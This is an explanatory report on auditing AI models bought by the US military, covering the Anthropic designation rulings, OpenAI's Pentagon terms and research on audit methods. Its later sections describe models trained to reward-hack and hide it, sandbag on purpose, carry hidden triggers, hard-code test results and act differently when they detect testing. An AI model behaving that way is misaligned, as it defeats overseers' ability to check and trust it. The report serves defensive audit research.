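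Restrictions that come from training are much harder to find. Refusals can disrupt an agency's work even without sabotage. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A tester could look for similar refusals in Claude Gov by giving it, its predecessor and a competitor's model the same secret set of military tasks. Outright refusals are easy to count, but a model that answers every question and does slightly worse on some subjects is harder to detect. A model that misbehaves only when it receives a rare signal may pass every ordinary test. Researchers have studied this problem by planting hidden behaviour in models and asking auditors to find it.

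These tests would also separate two restrictions that people often confused in the public debate. The usage policy was a contract term, and Anthropic said under oath that it had no technical means of enforcing it on the military's systems. But Anthropic also trains its models to follow certain values, and Claude Gov has some of the same protections as commercial Claude. A company may therefore have no control over a model after delivery, even though its training months earlier affects which requests the model refuses.

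### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. She also found that the designation violated section 3252 and was arbitrary. She ruled for the government on the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and in favor of some agencies that had taken no final action. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

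Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as a law about covert acts. Anthropic had insisted on its terms openly, and the government could not articulate a reason to expect sabotage. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so only its distrust of Anthropic set Claude apart.

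Lin noted that the department already tested each model on the kinds of task it intended to use it for. The government produced nothing to suggest that those tests would miss a vulnerability Anthropic had introduced. Lin ruled on that record and did not find that testing can expose every hidden flaw. The department also decides when to deploy future versions, so she saw no emergency that could excuse acting without notice.

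The law also required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He stated that none were, but the California court found that neither his determination nor his letters to the congressional committees discussed any alternative. Lin pointed to one alternative, removing Claude through ordinary procurement powers with the help Anthropic had offered.

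She also found fault with the risk assessment. The department's regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, No. 26-1049. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and is broader than section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design, integrity or operation.

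Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. As the National Law Review summarises it, they held that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design and operation when it trained in restrictions that stop the model from performing certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. According to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority defined "otherwise manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control".

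Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. The National Law Review draws a similar conclusion for ordinary software, since a supplier that can push updates could "manipulate" its product and one that can suspend a customer for non-payment could "deny" access to it.

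The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Anthropic had argued that he failed to consider narrower procurement actions and operational controls. The judges accepted his choice of a "clean break" over the delay, expense and uncertainty of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. The ruling therefore lets the department exclude a vendor under this law without first carrying out the kind of inspection an audit right would provide.

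The ruling changes how test results can affect a vendor's case. A vendor could use a clean inspection to rebut a charge of sabotage under Lin's reading of section 3252. But under the majority's reading of section 4713, a test in which Claude refuses a military task would support the designation, even if Anthropic had announced the refusal in advance and had a good reason for it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Those descriptions fit every large language model to some degree, including the ones that replaced Claude.

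The two rulings concern different statutes, and the majority in Washington accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the designation. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and found that the government acted because the company refused the "all lawful uses" term.

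Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

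### Why one inspection does not cover the next version

Reviewers can read the lines changed by a patch to ordinary software, but two versions of Claude may differ in every weight, and reviewers can't tell from a list of the differences what they do. Test results from the old version still provide a baseline and help testers decide where to look. But they measure only the old version, so a replacement has to go through the whole set of tests again.

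Even a full set of tests can miss some failures. Suppose a new model completes 1,000 randomly chosen intelligence tasks without an improper refusal. The department could then be about 95 per cent confident that the model fails on fewer than 0.3 per cent of tasks of that kind, a limit statisticians estimate by dividing three by the number of trials. The estimate does not extend to tasks the testers never drew. If someone had trained the model to fail only when a prompt names a particular operation, and no test prompt named it, the tests would not detect that behaviour.

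The department can avoid the problem for a time by keeping the version it has tested, as it could with an open-weight model if the licence allows. But the military falls behind as newer models improve, and it will eventually want the replacement.

The government can build a serious argument on these limits. The government depends on a company that trains every new version, knows the model better than any outside tester and has said publicly that it will not support some lawful military uses. If the model fails in combat, soldiers bear the consequences. Claude also reached the military inside other contractors' products, so the government argued that ordinary procurement powers would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side in Washington, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight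 to the uncertainty this creates for operations.

This argument's weakness is that it applies to almost every supplier of a closed model. Accepting "any lawful use" does not change a company's model, and the company still trains its next version as privately as Anthropic does. A vendor planning sabotage would also have little reason to announce its objections first.

Anthropic has the better case on the facts about the delivered model. It says that other people run the servers and the department decides what to install, so the company could not interfere without someone else's help. Officials had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and they recorded no supply-chain concern before 2 March. On 4 March, two days after Michael signed his memorandum, he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government has since discussed working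 with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in several sensitive areas. That conduct is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

But Anthropic's declarations cover what it can do to a model after delivery. It builds in its restrictions during training, and the department can examine them only through its own tests unless a contract gives it access to the weights and training records.

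## The OpenAI agreement: auditing a model that stays in the vendor's cloud

On 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI signed an agreement to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI keeps its model in a cloud, runs its own filters around it and continues to update them. It can therefore watch and change its system after deployment, whereas Anthropic says it can neither see nor change Claude Gov once it hands over the finished model. A government auditor would depend on OpenAI for access to most of what is worth inspecting.

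### The published terms

OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) the next day and extended it on 2 March. According to the post, the deal rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The models run only in the cloud, not on edge devices (computers inside drones and other field equipment). OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack and says it won't supply models without safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop".

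The contract extracts in the same post are looser than the red lines. They let the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", which is the "any lawful use" term that Anthropic refused. They bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that keeping the model in the cloud closes this gap because a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is plausible for a drone flying through radio jamming, but less convincing for a weapon with a working data link, which could receive its targets from a model in a data centre.

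Under language added on 2 March, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The language also covers personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that the word "intentionally" may mean the ban does not cover information about Americans that turns up during a broader search. The limits also refer to laws and policies that the government interprets. OpenAI says the contract fixes those laws and policies as they stood at signing, but Tillipman notes that nobody can assess how that would work without the full text.

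These differences would affect an audit's findings. Suppose a log shows that analysts searched a foreign database and received thousands of records about Americans. An auditor might find a violation of OpenAI's red line but no violation of the contract, because nobody intended to search for Americans. An audit clause therefore has to state whether the red line or the contract is the standard.

None of the published terms gives the government a right to inspect the weights, filters or logs, though the unpublished parts of the agreement may. OpenAI says its architecture will let the company "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. This would let OpenAI check how the government uses the model, but it would not give the government a right to audit OpenAI.

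### What the government would have to ask for

Anthropic can monitor the commercial version of Claude in real time and intervene if it detects harmful activity, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* (2026). OpenAI's classified deployment is closer to that arrangement than to Claude Gov. This is odd, because the Pentagon complained that Anthropic might interfere with a model during an operation. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of a vendor disabling the model mid-operation. The terms may remove that risk contractually, since the department decides what is lawful. But the technical risk is higher with OpenAI, because a company that updates its own filters can block a request it allowed the day before, perhaps by accident.

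Military users can send the model questions and count the refusals without OpenAI's help, but with only black-box access they cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

To do better, the government would need a test copy with the same weights, prompts and filters as the operational system. OpenAI would keep the copy unchanged during the test and let testers switch off each filter separately. If the copy in a hypothetical test refused 40 of 1,000 intelligence tasks with the filters on and 10 with them off, the filters would account for most of the refusals. The government would also need a dated list of every change to the operational system and the log of blocked requests. The intermediary access that Casper and colleagues describe could cover the weights.

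A test copy would also help keep the tests secret. If testers ran their secret questions on the operational system, the questions would pass through software that OpenAI controls, including classifiers. A classifier is usually a smaller model that reads a prompt or an answer and scores it for signs of a prohibited use. OpenAI could learn what the government tests for, even if it didn't intend to cheat. The contract could prevent this by requiring that test logs stay on government storage and forbidding OpenAI to train on them.

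OpenAI's post does not name the company that operates the computers running the model. If a separate cloud provider operates them, the audit clause has to bind that provider too, as it would for Claude Gov.

The cleared staff could make an audit easier, since they can explain a fault to government testers who have never seen the model's internals. But they would be poor auditors themselves, because OpenAI pays them and some of them are responsible for making the deployment succeed.

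OpenAI supports some forms of outside scrutiny. In July, OpenAI (2026) published principles for national security work that also apply to its existing Pentagon agreement. In them, the company acknowledges that it "is not a government oversight body" and offers to help such bodies build the technical understanding they need. In October, it told California's governor that it supported annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). However, its offer to help oversight bodies is weaker than a right, because the company can decide how much help to give.

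### When a filter blocks a lawful use

An analyst tracing a foreign arms network might give the model phone locations bought from a broker and ask which phones visited a certain warehouse. Some of the phones could belong to Americans. The department's lawyers might have approved the search as foreign intelligence, but OpenAI's classifier could still score the request as domestic surveillance and block it. Tillipman asks whether the permission for lawful use or the vendor's control of the safety stack would take precedence in such a case, and the published terms don't resolve the question.

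OpenAI could point out that the contract requires lawful uses to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and that the March language covers commercially bought data. The department could reply that the protocols are its own and that the analyst was not deliberately tracking any American. OpenAI also says it has full discretion over the safety stack, which would help its case, but this comes from its own description of the deal, not from the contract extracts.

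Pentagon policy favours the department. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this to cover technical guardrails as well as contract terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to expect some friction. By Tillipman's account, he told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". She says he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", and expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

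On the other hand, The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* (2026) reports that Altman said when he announced the deal that the department wanted technical safeguards too. The two sides may well agree about most requests, since neither has much reason to want a model that helps a careless user break the law. The hard cases are requests that the department's lawyers have already approved.

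The procedure for resolving such a dispute is also unclear. HigherGov, a website that tracks government contracts, lists OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal as an other transaction agreement. The Contract Disputes Act, which sets the procedure for disputes under standard contracts, does not apply to these agreements, so any procedure has to come from the negotiated text. Even under a standard contract, a company usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money later. Payment months later would not help the analyst, or OpenAI if the disputed search had already gone ahead.

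OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms, but Tillipman doubts that this would always be possible in practice. She cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. A September ruling also gives OpenAI a reason to hesitate before blocking a request. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because the company had trained restrictions into Claude. The same reasoning could apply to a filter that stops lawful military work, although the court did not rule on OpenAI's filters.

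An audit right could establish what happened when a request was blocked, though it would not decide whose interpretation prevails. For each blocked request, the log should include the prompt, the classifier's version and score, the score at which it blocks, and the name of anyone who reviewed the decision. Both sides could then see whether the classifier had caught a forbidden use or only reacted to the words "phone locations", and argue about the threshold rather than each other's motives. Without these records, the department would have only an error message, because OpenAI would hold the rest of the evidence.

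Despite these difficulties, Tillipman considers the safety stack possibly the deal's most meaningful protection on paper, because it can prevent misuse that a contract can only address afterwards. That supports OpenAI's claim to have stronger safeguards than Anthropic, whose restrictions on Claude Gov relied on the contract and the model's training. But the claim depends on how well the filters work, which outsiders cannot measure.

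### The released contract papers

More of the agreement became public in September 2026, when *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described over 400 pages of contract documents. The Intercept, a news site, obtained them through a freedom of information lawsuit with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which posted them online. The documents cover the 2025 prototype deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and later amendments. Many pages are heavily redacted.

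OpenAI's amendment of 27 February provides for the embedded engineers the company had announced. The Pentagon can send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands (the headquarters that run military operations). So OpenAI employees may work close to the people who use the model in a war.

The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The section might let military testers inspect the model, let OpenAI monitor the military, or only set up a committee, so its title alone is poor evidence that the government has an audit right.

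Biddle found no such section in the released xAI and Google papers, but these were earlier prototype papers, not classified agreements like OpenAI's. The government had not yet produced the two companies' agreements for classified networks, so the missing section doesn't show that they agreed to less oversight. News outlets had reported no further release by late November 2026.

All four agreements allow the companies to receive sensitive information from the department, which can include benchmark datasets for military uses. If a developer uses these datasets to improve its model, the department can no longer rely on them for acceptance tests.

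The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that the public needs independent assessments. Her objection is strong if the department treats the forecasts as findings. The forecasts could still be useful as a list of things to test, since the developer usually knows about a new model's weaknesses first.

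The size of the OpenAI deal is uncertain. HigherGov gives its potential value as $1,999,999, about a hundredth of the figure in Biddle's article. The smaller number may be the money committed so far and the larger a ceiling. The difference could matter because the clause on the Comptroller General's access to records is mandatory only above $5 million.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

The most disputed passage in the papers concerns a military version of OpenAI's technology. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a contract document, P00003, which lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" as one of OpenAI's deliverables. The document defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI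 agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

An OpenAI spokesman said that the document appeared to be an early draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company.

The government's handling of the papers makes the denials harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the released files is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that P00003 was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days afterwards the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date. A clerical mistake could explain all this. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, so it has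 its own dispute with the company.)

Both denials concern a phrase in a contract, so they do not settle whether OpenAI has built a model that refuses fewer military requests. The February amendment for classified networks still has a heading about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", but the text beneath it is redacted. The heading suggests that the Mission Models remained part of the deal, but it does not show how they differ from commercial models or whether OpenAI ever delivered one.

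A military customer could have good reasons to want fewer refusals. Ordinary ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and an officer planning a lawful strike might find such a model useless. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means a model with few safeguards or none. It could also mean a model trained to answer military questions but still refuse other dangerous requests, with OpenAI's filters around it. Supplying such a model would be consistent with OpenAI's promise not to supply models without safety training.

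Outsiders can't tell which description is right by testing ChatGPT, because the consumer product may have different weights, prompts and filters. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour don't settle the question either. In a reply to Amnesty International (2026), the company described its "commercial model behavior standards" and listed its red lines for the Department of War separately, so it is unclear whether the military model follows the commercial standards in full.

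A cleared officer who counted refusals on the classified system could not tell from the count alone whether the model's weights had been changed. Fine-tuning could lower the count, but so could a more permissive system prompt or a looser filter. A tester could check for different weights in two ways, both of which require OpenAI's cooperation. The first is to run the commercial and military models on identical tasks with the same system prompt and with the filters and random variation turned off. If their answers still differed, the likely cause would be different weights. The second is to compare hashes of the two weights files, though the tester would need to confirm that those files were the ones in use.

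### What Microsoft could see in Azure

OpenAI's assurance that it can verify its red lines depends on its being able to see how a customer uses its system. Microsoft's experience in Israel shows that a company can host a military customer's data for years and know little about how it is used. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls (summarised in Human Rights Watch, 2025).

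Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI services to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft acknowledged in the same statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Fortune reported that Microsoft did not answer when asked whether it or the outside firm had consulted the Israeli military.

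After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants, to conduct a second review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees on 25 September, Microsoft's president (Smith, 2025) said the review had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

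Microsoft did not open the ministry's files. Smith said the company does not look at customers' content in this type of investigation because it respects their privacy. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. A reviewer can tell from such records that a customer's storage has grown suddenly, but not that the stored files are phone calls. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

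The May finding of "no evidence" was therefore weak evidence of proper use, because the company had searched only where it was willing and able to look. Journalists helped the second review by telling the company what to look for.

Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the ministry had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. The company also noted press reports that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud. The alleged surveillance may therefore have continued without Microsoft's services.

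The follow-up steps deal mostly with what Microsoft knows before and around a contract, and none involves opening customer content. The company is tightening the review it does before signing national security deals, examining how it manages employees' security clearances in some foreign markets, and giving staff a way to report concerns anonymously.

OpenAI should be able to see more than Microsoft did, because its classifiers have to process prompts to work, whereas Microsoft chose not to read the ministry's files. But an analyst's question and the attached data usually don't show how the military obtained the data or what it will do with the answer. A request to translate 500 phone calls looks the same whether or not a court approved the wiretap.

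Secrecy also limits who at OpenAI can act on a warning. A cleared researcher who sees a classified prompt that seems to cross a red line cannot forward it to colleagues without clearances, who may include most of the company's executives and lawyers. For OpenAI's monitoring to work as a check, the agreement would have to specify which employees may read flagged prompts and whom they may tell outside the chain of command.

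## Audit experiments: what testers find with and without the weights

A government with full access to a vendor's model still has to find any faults in it. Researchers use auditing games to measure how often auditors succeed. One group trains a hidden fault into a model, and another group, not told what the fault is, tries to find it.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential game of this kind. The researchers trained a language model to reward-hack, which meant seeking high marks from the system that grades answers during training, whether or not the answers served the user. They also trained it not to disclose this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams examined the model without being told its objective, and three found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*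 (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team with only black-box access failed.

One technique from the game requires no access to the weights. The auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained not to reveal what it learned when replying as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user.

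The result favours Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access, but it rests on one model and one unsuccessful team. It also cannot show whether access to the weights or to the training data made the difference, which matters because a military contract might grant only one of them.

### AuditBench

Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The researchers prepared 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and further training had taught it not to admit the behaviour. The agent investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. Each run ended with ten guesses and was scored generously,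 as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Access | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that makes the target write users' messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the first words of the target's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
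| Chat, plus records of 50 conversations from an automated test | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the target's internal computations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

No white-box tool matched the best black-box ones. Some helped on the easiest targets, where the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with tougher training against disclosure, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

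The investigator agent was part of the problem. One version of the model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A white-box tool correctly identified internal features related to programming competitions, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A stronger agent or a human expert might have followed the clue.

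Weights are still useful to an auditor despite these results, because whoever holds them can also run every black-box test. "Black-box" access in these experiments also includes more than most vendors offer. The three best tools require control over the raw text that enters the model, but a commercial chat service usually wraps each request in its own formatting. A contract that grants only "query access" could therefore limit the tester to the 35.5 per cent method.

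### Models that underperform on purpose

In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon feared that a vendor might deliver a model trained to do worse at some tasks. Researchers use the term "sandbagging" for deliberate underperformance in tests. Taylor, Black and colleagues staged two games to see whether auditors could detect it (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Most of these researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

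In the harder game, a red team supplied five models, of which two sandbagged and three were harmless. To attract suspicion, the red team had given two of the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had all the weights and spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are small classifiers used to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

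The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It wrote that it was confident only one model, code-named Cedar, should be deployed, but Cedar was sandbagging. Cedar's wrong answers looked just like those of a weaker but honest model. The team was also 95 per cent sure that another model, Yew, was sandbagging, but Yew was a copy of the harmless model the team had been using for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing.

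The probes had pointed to Cedar, but the team did not rely on them because they were hard to validate and also reacted to the double negatives in a harmless model.

The blue team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It trained models on a single correct worked answer to see whether their scores would jump. Cedar's did, and the team identified it as a sandbagger. The team ran out of time to try this on tasks that use software tools, where the other sandbagger was holding back, and missed that model. It finished with two correct classifications out of five, when random guessing would average 2.5. Later analysis showed that the same method would have raised the missed model's score by about 35 percentage points.

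Fine-tuning was better at restoring the sandbaggers' performance than at detecting sandbagging. A single demonstration restored both sandbaggers' full performance on the demonstrated task, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. A military buyer who mainly wants a working model could fine-tune it without establishing intent. The contract would have to permit fine-tuning, which a query-only licence may not.

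False alarms matter when a finding could end a contract. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examined an ordinary Llama model with no planted quirk. It correctly reported that it had found none in only 49 per cent of attempts with one prompt and 53 per cent with another. Suppose a test wrongly flags half of all sound models but catches 90 per cent of faulty ones, and one delivered model in 100 is faulty. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 90 faulty ones and about 4,950 sound ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged models would be faulty.

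### Trading access for more tests

An auditor with little access can sometimes compensate by running more tests. To measure this tradeoff, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors. They varied the networks' size, how much of the target's internal activity they received and how many queries they could make. They scored two of their three tasks by the probability that the auditor ranks a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect auditor scores 1.

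One task was to spot lies by four open-weight language models. With 3,000 transcripts and no view of the internal layers, the auditor averaged 0.90. With a view of one layer, it reached 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. Seeing more layers added almost nothing. A vendor that refuses to hand over its weights might therefore agree to release the activity of a single layer during an audit, and the auditor would lose little.

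These scores apply to the kind of lie the auditor trained on. With full access and the most data, it averaged 0.99 on familiar lies but 0.67 on new kinds, and extra data sometimes made it worse. A lie detector that does well in a vendor's demonstration may therefore be close to useless against a new kind of lie.

In another task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Internal data raised the average to roughly 0.69. (Checking that the answers come from the right model at all is a related problem with its own methods.)

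Access to the model's internals hardly mattered for the remaining task, estimating how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups. That difference is a property of the outputs, so testers benefited from more queries but not from more internal data. A targeting model's false-alarm rate at a given threshold is also a property of its outputs, so a tester measuring it needs a large set of correctly labelled images more than access to the weights.

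### How many tests it takes

Queries alone can be enough to find a fault that affects common inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) built eight models that predict how stroke patients will fare and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, black-box access. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, although a script written by people who knew the three types of flaw found all 24. Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60 per cent failed, mostly because the irregularity was real but small.

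One type of flaw made a model underestimate risk for a subgroup of 6 to 13 per cent of patients. At 6 per cent, a tester who picks 49 patients at random has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the subgroup.

If a fault appears on a randomly drawn test input with probability *p*, then *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 0.05 when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small.

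| How often the fault appears | Chance that 1,000 tests all miss it | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 3 million | 4.6 million |

Thirty thousand tests are practical for an image detector, because a computer can compare each output with a label. They are much less practical for a language model that writes intelligence summaries. If an expert needs two minutes to check each answer, checking 30,000 takes 1,000 hours. Even that number of tests is enough only if the expert recognises every fault, and an expert who notices half of them needs twice as many tests.

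A deployed system encounters rare inputs faster than testers do. A detector that scores 50,000 vehicles a day would hit a 1-in-10,000 fault about five times a day. Field logs therefore extend the test after delivery, provided the contract requires keeping them and somebody reads them.

The formula also shows that more tests cannot expose a trigger that none of them contains. If a detector ignores any launcher that carries a certain painted mark, and no test image shows the mark, then *p* is zero for the tests, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 1 whether *n* is 30,000 or 30 million. Estimating how often a fault occurs this way assumes that inputs are random, but in war an enemy who knows the mark can paint it on every launcher.

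An auditor can do better than chance by searching deliberately. In one of the AuditBench behaviours, the model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the agent made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Such a search depends on the model's output revealing something about the trigger, so a failed search does not yield a probability like those in the table.

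### Searching the weights for a trigger

In 2020, before large language models were common, the American intelligence agencies' research agency, IARPA, began a programme called TrojAI to detect hidden triggers, or trojans, in finished models. It concentrated on finished models because organisations often get their models from outside suppliers and cannot see how they were trained. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to look for trojans.

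Weight analysis searches a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, especially when the auditor has reference models to compare. In very large models, the signs of a trojan become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from suspicious behaviour to an input that would cause it. It was arguably the programme's most successful approach, but it needs far more computing power. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search.

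Detectors that work well on one set of models also may not work well on another. In a round on language models, four detectors separated clean models from trojaned ones perfectly. When the testers tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, performance varied widely and at worst fell to about the level of guessing. In a different round, on question-answering models, the typical drop was small. A vendor's claim that a scanner found nothing is therefore hard to interpret unless the scanner has been tested on similar models and faults.

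An audit is more likely to succeed on a compact drone-image detector than on a language model. A buyer could improve the chances by asking the vendor for several clean models of the same design as references.

Testers who find a trigger still may not know who planted it, or whether anyone did, because models can develop similar weaknesses by accident. A model may learn to associate cows with grass, for instance, because most pictures of cows include it. An enemy can exploit such a shortcut as easily as a planted trigger. Engineers cannot reliably remove a trojan without harming the model's normal performance, so the safer remedy for a commander is usually to use a different model.

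### When a model recognises a test

The calculations above assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which advanced language models detected that they were being evaluated and behaved differently. If that happens in an audit, the tester measures the fault rate on inputs that look like tests. A fault that affects one operational request in 1,000 might almost never appear in the test, and running more tests would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

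This weakens a passing result more than a failing one, which still shows something definite about the model. A model that passes might fail on a request that doesn't look like a test.

Testers can make tests harder to distinguish from real use. They can replay real requests from the classified network with the operational system prompt and tools. They can also mix test questions into ordinary traffic and compare the answers with logged answers to similar requests. Neither method covers situations that have not yet occurred, such as the opening hours of a war.

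Fine-tuning may not solve the problem either. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model could perform well on examples it recognises as training and still underperform elsewhere. They had not observed this in their own models, which followed a fixed rule about when to underperform. In December 2025 they thought current models probably could not hide sandbagging reliably without special training, but they gave no strong assurance of this, and models have become much more capable since. The concern applies mainly to general-purpose language models, because a detector trained only on drone images has not learned how people test AI.

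### Faults that no feasible test can find

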